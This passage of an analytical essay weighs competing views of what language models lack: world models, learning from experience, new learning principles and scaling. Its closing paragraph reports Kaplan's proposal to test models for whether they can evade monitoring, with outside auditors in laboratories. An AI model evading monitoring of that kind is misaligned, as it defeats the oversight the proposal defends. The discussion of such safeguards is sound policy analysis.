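- **Simulation.** An AI researcher can't tell whether a simulated negotiation is realistic if it has never seen a real one. Some of the facts don't exist yet, since what customers will pay for a new product only becomes known when someone offers it to them.

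The second point has good evidence. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding test, according to Reed, and coding is the field where automatic grading works best. The first point is weaker. A person who starts a new job has no data about that job either. She brings general skills and gets her first examples at work, and a model that learned as efficiently could do the same. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But laboratories have varied problems, in the simulated offices they buy and in the work their customers already give to agents. Reed doesn't show that this variety is insufficient, though it may be.

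Patel's reply about data is also incomplete. He argues that public training data has improved mainly because machine learning researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text, work that AI systems could take over. This argument holds only where the raw data exists. The transformer, his own example, moved easily from translation to images, but it still needed millions of images.

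How much the two disagree in practice depends on how much of the remaining work has to wait for the world outside the laboratory. If AI can speed up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If half the work consists of waiting for experience from real jobs, even infinitely fast AI researchers can only double the pace. GPT-3 and GPT-6 came out about six years apart, so fitting that much progress into one year takes a sixfold speed-up, which is possible only if less than a sixth of the work has to wait. That may well be true of progress in mathematics and coding, since computers can run the experiments and check the results. Unless the AI researchers first find a method that needs only a few episodes, that share is probably much larger for learning to edit a podcast, because each real episode reaches an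 audience only once.

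## How research is directed without an agreed diagnosis

Companies have to choose what to build before anyone settles what language models lack, and they have put most of their money into an approach that many researchers doubted. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research.

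TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* both apply the 76% to all 475 survey respondents, but probably fewer people answered the question, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If about as many chose AGI as chose reasoning, the 76% amounts to about 200 people.

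The question was also ambiguous about what counted as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in September 2024, while the survey's panel was working. Respondents who counted reinforcement learning as a current approach were judging something quite different from those who pictured GPT-4 with more data.

Later events haven't refuted the majority's judgement, because the best models of 2026 still can't do many ordinary jobs. But some of the reasons for it now look weak. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, thought that models needed structured reasoning in addition to neural networks. Her evidence, in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, was that models could solve Olympiad problems but failed at arithmetic any schoolchild could do. Developers have since fixed most of these failures by letting models write out their steps or run code. Of the respondents who answered the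 reasoning questions, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Half looks much too high for mathematics. The 2026 proofs relied on a symbolic program, Lean, mainly to check what the language models had found.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the study, complained to New Scientist about vast investments in scaling without comparable efforts at understanding. The imbalance has continued. The best-known start-ups pursuing other approaches have raised about $5 billion in total, less than three weeks of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at its July 2026 rate. Investors may still agree with the 76%, because larger models sell well whether or not they lead to AGI.

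| Supposed obstacle | Proposed remedy | Who is betting on it | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grasp of the physical world | World models | LeCun's AMI Labs | $1.03 billion raised |
| Dependence on human knowledge | Learning from experience | Silver's Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion raised |
| Poor generalisation | A new learning principle | Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion raised |
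| None that scale won't remove | Better prediction, more reinforcement learning | The large laboratories | $100 billion a year in revenue at two of them |

### World models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which investors valued at $3.5 billion before it had a product or any research of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. He thinks language records too little of the world. In InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models et récolte 1 milliard*, he gives the example of an 18-month-old child, who understands gravity and knows that hidden objects still exist long before mastering language. AMI Labs is pursuing world models, which are systems that predict how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions.

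A system that predicted video pixel by pixel would waste effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a roadside tree. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description instead. An encoder f turns the present scene x and a later scene y into lists of numbers, and a predictor g tries to get from one list to the other. Training reduces

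‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

The encoder can now ignore the leaves and keep the position of an approaching car. But it could also give the same numbers for every scene, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything. LeJEPA, a version that LeCun and Randall Balestriero introduced in November 2025, prevents this by also pushing the encoder's outputs towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with equal spread in every direction.

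Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem about when this works, which LeCun, Balestriero and David Klindt proved in May 2026. The theorem covers worlds whose hidden variables, such as an object's position and speed, change by fixed rules plus random noise. In such worlds, LeJEPA is guaranteed to recover the true variables, up to a rotation, only if they are Gaussian.

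They tested it on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the system's description accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. When the data came from a program that moved the arm to achieve a goal, the description never accounted for more than 50%. This is a practical problem for AMI Labs, which wants to work with manufacturers, because nearly all the data from a working factory comes from machines moving to achieve a goal.

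Other results suggest that the approach can work with smaller models and less computation. VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-weight model from December 2025, roughly matched the best 2-billion-weight models at understanding images, with about a third as many decoding operations. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026), LeCun and Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small model with the right data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That counts against treating size as a measure of understanding, but it doesn't show that an LLM's poorer picture of the world keeps it from doing a job.

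*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) tried to test the supposed obstacle more directly, with an invented game called FLUX. The game starts with five cells containing 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2. Two players, the Shrinker and the Amplifier, take turns to double a cell or halve it, rounding down, and a cell that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one cell remains, and the Amplifier wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has happened after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three cells are left, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

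An LLM translated a game's written rules into a simulator, in which a simple learning program practised for 30,000 games. The program then played GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It won 79% of the games, the LLMs won 11%, and invalid moves accounted for the rest. The LLMs lost track of the total or chose cells that no longer existed.

Alaswad and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but their baselines suggest that a world model wasn't the deciding factor. A handwritten rule that looked one move ahead, without using the simulator, won all 1,000 games it played as Amplifier against the trained program. The LLMs won only 10% to 16% of their games in the same role against the same program, about the same as random play. The LLMs played badly, but they were old models by 2026 and had no practice, while the trained program had practiced for 30,000 games. And since an LLM wrote the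 simulator, a model that could run code could presumably have built its own world model and searched for the best move.

### Learning from experience

The FLUX program better illustrates a different bet, that AI should learn from the results of its own actions instead of from human writing. David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that eventually runs out. Silver and Richard Sutton wrote a paper predicting an "Era of Experience", in which agents keep adapting for months or years. Sutton is pursuing a similar approach with Khurram Javed at Oak Lab.

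The FLUX program learned with one of the simplest methods of this kind, Q-learning. It keeps a rating Q for every move a in every position s, and after each move it applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.2 · [r + 0.92 · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is any immediate reward, and max Q(s′, a′) is the rating of the best move in the next position. Suppose the program rates a move at 0.5, and rates the best move in the position it leads to at 1. With no immediate reward, the first move's rating rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.92 − 0.5) = 0.584. Over many games, information about wins spreads back to the moves that led to them. The formula uses no human examples, so human skill doesn't limit how well the program can play.

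The formula needs a reward and a great many attempts. Ineffable plans to train its agents, which it calls "superlearners", in simulated environments, but these are much harder to build for offices than for games. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that the agents are supposed to develop their own world models. LeCun's robot arm result suggests that an agent that pursues rewards may see too narrow a part of its world to model it well, although the result applies only to LeJEPA.

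In June 2026, Ineffable arranged to use Google Cloud's newest Nvidia chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September, it gave six senior recruits the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Neither development shows whether the company's method works. A good test would be whether an agent that has mastered many simulated environments needs less practice in a new one than an untrained agent does. If it doesn't, each new job will need its own simulator.

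### A new principle, or more of the same

Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is betting that models generalise poorly because of something a new learning principle could fix. He keeps his explanation secret, so outsiders can only say that it would be confirmed if a model trained on the same data with a different learning rule lost performance more slowly as tasks became less like its training tasks.

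Jerry Tworek, who had a key role in building OpenAI's reasoning models, has left to found Core Automation. He considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces. LeCun, Silver, Sutskever and Tworek have all worked at laboratories that build leading models, and they emphasise four different obstacles. They could all be partly right, but these differences make it hard to believe that insiders share a diagnosis.

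The large laboratories mostly don't name an obstacle. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki as writing that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". Compression here means predicting data well enough to store it in less space. The argument is that easy tokens stop contributing much error early in training, and the remaining error is concentrated in tokens that require more understanding, such as the last line of a proof. A network that keeps improving therefore has to learn whatever produces those tokens. Reinforcement learning then makes the ability usable.

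OpenAI's experience with mathematics supports Pachocki. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* recounts that after the move to a better predictor, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. But any surprising ability counts as a success for the bet on better predictors, and nobody has said which missing ability would count as a failure. Pachocki could make his forecast testable by saying whether he expects a model with a loss of 0.68 to be able to learn a job.

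There is better quantitative evidence for spending on reasoning. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, reasoning models have raised the highest score on its capabilities index by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score from any kind of model grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. It dates the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Either the date is imprecise, which is likely with so few models, or something else started the acceleration.

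### Looking for the diagnosis first

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network to find out how it produces an answer. This work has produced two of the best explanations of particular failures. Bai and colleagues found out why small networks miss the middle digits of a product, and Lindsey and colleagues found signals that lead Claude to answer when it should decline. People already knew about both failures, and Bai and colleagues could also compare the failing network with one that succeeded. Nobody has a generally intelligent network to compare with today's models, so researchers can't apply the method to the main question in the same way.

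One can instead start from what general intelligence requires. Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, attempts this in *What General Intelligence Requires*, drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints. Bakshi argues that they can't be reduced to one another, so no single advance can produce AGI. People are the only example of general intelligence, so human habits are easily mistaken for requirements. Bakshi keeps only constraints that any general intelligence would have to meet, but deciding which ones those are is a matter of judgement.

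*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic attempt to predict failures, avoids that question. It starts from the observation that an average score is a poor guide to performance on any one problem. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, but a user can't tell from that score whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy.

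The researchers wrote 18 scales for the demands that a task can make, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+. They had an LLM rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they plotted how a model's success fell as the demand rose, and used the curve to estimate the model's ability. If a new question demands 4 on one scale and a model's ability there is only 2, the model will probably fail, even if it meets the question's other demands.

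Predictions based on these ratings were more accurate than those from two less transparent methods, one that used numerical representations of the questions and one that used a language model trained to forecast success. The advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. The profiles also gave some indication of what improves a model. Larger networks mostly scored higher on knowledge, while models with long chains of thought scored higher on reasoning and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds.

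Zhou and colleagues also rate the volume of a task separately from the abilities it requires. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require more mathematical ability. That distinction would have helped in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they consider these human categories uninformative about AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include both among the ten abilities they use to define AGI.

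The profiles are only a partial diagnosis. Like Hendrycks's scores, they show where a model is weak but not why, although Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal. The scales also cover only the demands that someone thought to include. Because the test consists of existing benchmark questions, it can't show whether a model would get better at a job over six months.

### Whether progress needs a diagnosis

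An agreed diagnosis may not matter much for building AGI. Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped in the short run, but general methods that made better use of growing computation eventually did better. In chess, for example, programs based on massive search beat programs based on human strategy. Researchers who rely on a theory of what language models lack could again be trusting their own understanding too much.

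Recent history partly supports this. Models learned to multiply by writing out the steps before anyone explained why they had failed. But OpenAI made a small diagnosis of its own when it decided to train for written reasoning after GPT-4 had proved able to use it. Sutton's lesson also doesn't specify how to use the computation. OpenAI used it for a larger network in GPT-4.5 and for more reinforcement learning in o3, and o3 performed much better. The large laboratories can appeal to the lesson because their methods improve with scale, but so can Silver, who can argue that training on human text is itself a way of building in human knowledge.

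Disagreement about what drove past progress makes the lesson harder to apply. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. One sign of this is that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an earlier study from outside the company, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Patel, however, gives most of the credit to data that companies paid for.

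Much of this is a difference in definitions. Estimates like the sixfold one compare how much computation models need to reach the same score. Better training methods and better training examples both reduce that amount, so both count as algorithmic progress, though Patel would classify the better examples as data.

Even with agreed definitions, the credit given to data and to methods might depend on which we count first. Suppose a model needs 6 units of computation to reach some score. New data alone cuts this to 2 units, a new method alone cuts it to 4, and the two together cut it to 1. If we add the data first, it makes training three times as efficient, and the method then doubles that efficiency. If we add the method first, it makes training only 1.5 times as efficient, and the data then multiplies that efficiency by 4. On a logarithmic scale, the data's share of the total gain is 61%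 when added first and 77% when added second, and neither order is more correct.

Researchers use computation both to train final models and to run the many experiments that lead them to better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which can be true even if the final training runs are small.

Part of the disagreement is real, though, and it matters for Sutton's bitter lesson. If better learning methods drove the gains, the lesson has held up well. If the gains came from lawyers and programmers writing examples for one skill after another, laboratories have been adding human knowledge by hand, which Sutton warned against. By his argument, those gains should eventually level off.

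### What planners lose

Without a diagnosis, forecasters rely mostly on trends and opinions, and their dates differ widely. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 machine learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The AI Futures Project now gives roughly even odds for something similar before 2028. Some of the difference is because the survey predates reasoning models. But dates can also differ widely because the choice of trend depends on the diagnosis. Someone who thinks frozen weights are the obstacle should watch progress in continual learning rather than the loss curve, which is the trend to watch if there is no obstacle.

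Funders also can't tell which work should come first, or whether one success would be enough, and the odds of success depend heavily on the second question. Suppose that each of four research programmes has an independent 25% chance of removing its obstacle within five years. If only one of the obstacles is real, funding all four gives a 25% chance of success, and most of the money is wasted. If removing any one of them would be enough, the chance is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If all four are real, as Bakshi's argument would suggest, every programme must succeed, and the chance is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%.

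Sudden gains are harder to prepare for, and hard to interpret even afterwards. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index than Claude Opus 4.6 did two months earlier. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, such a gain usually takes roughly six months. Anthropic calculated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

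In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether the jump was a fluke, or whether Anthropic had just caught up with its rivals on the index. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of computation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. In that case, it had brought future gains forward and couldn't keep up the pace. The next model, Opus 4.7, was close to the old trend, which seemed to favour these explanations. METR's later estimate that progress had nearly doubled suggests that the change was more lasting. A government deciding in April whether to hurry its preparations would have had no good way to choose between these explanations.

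Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss doesn't depend on a diagnosis. He proposes measuring each model's abilities after training, testing directly whether it can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and placing outside auditors in the laboratories. Developers would also wait a while before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. These measures could catch a dangerous ability that nobody had predicted, if somebody thought to test for it. They would give much less warning than a good diagnosis, because the laboratory would already have built the model.
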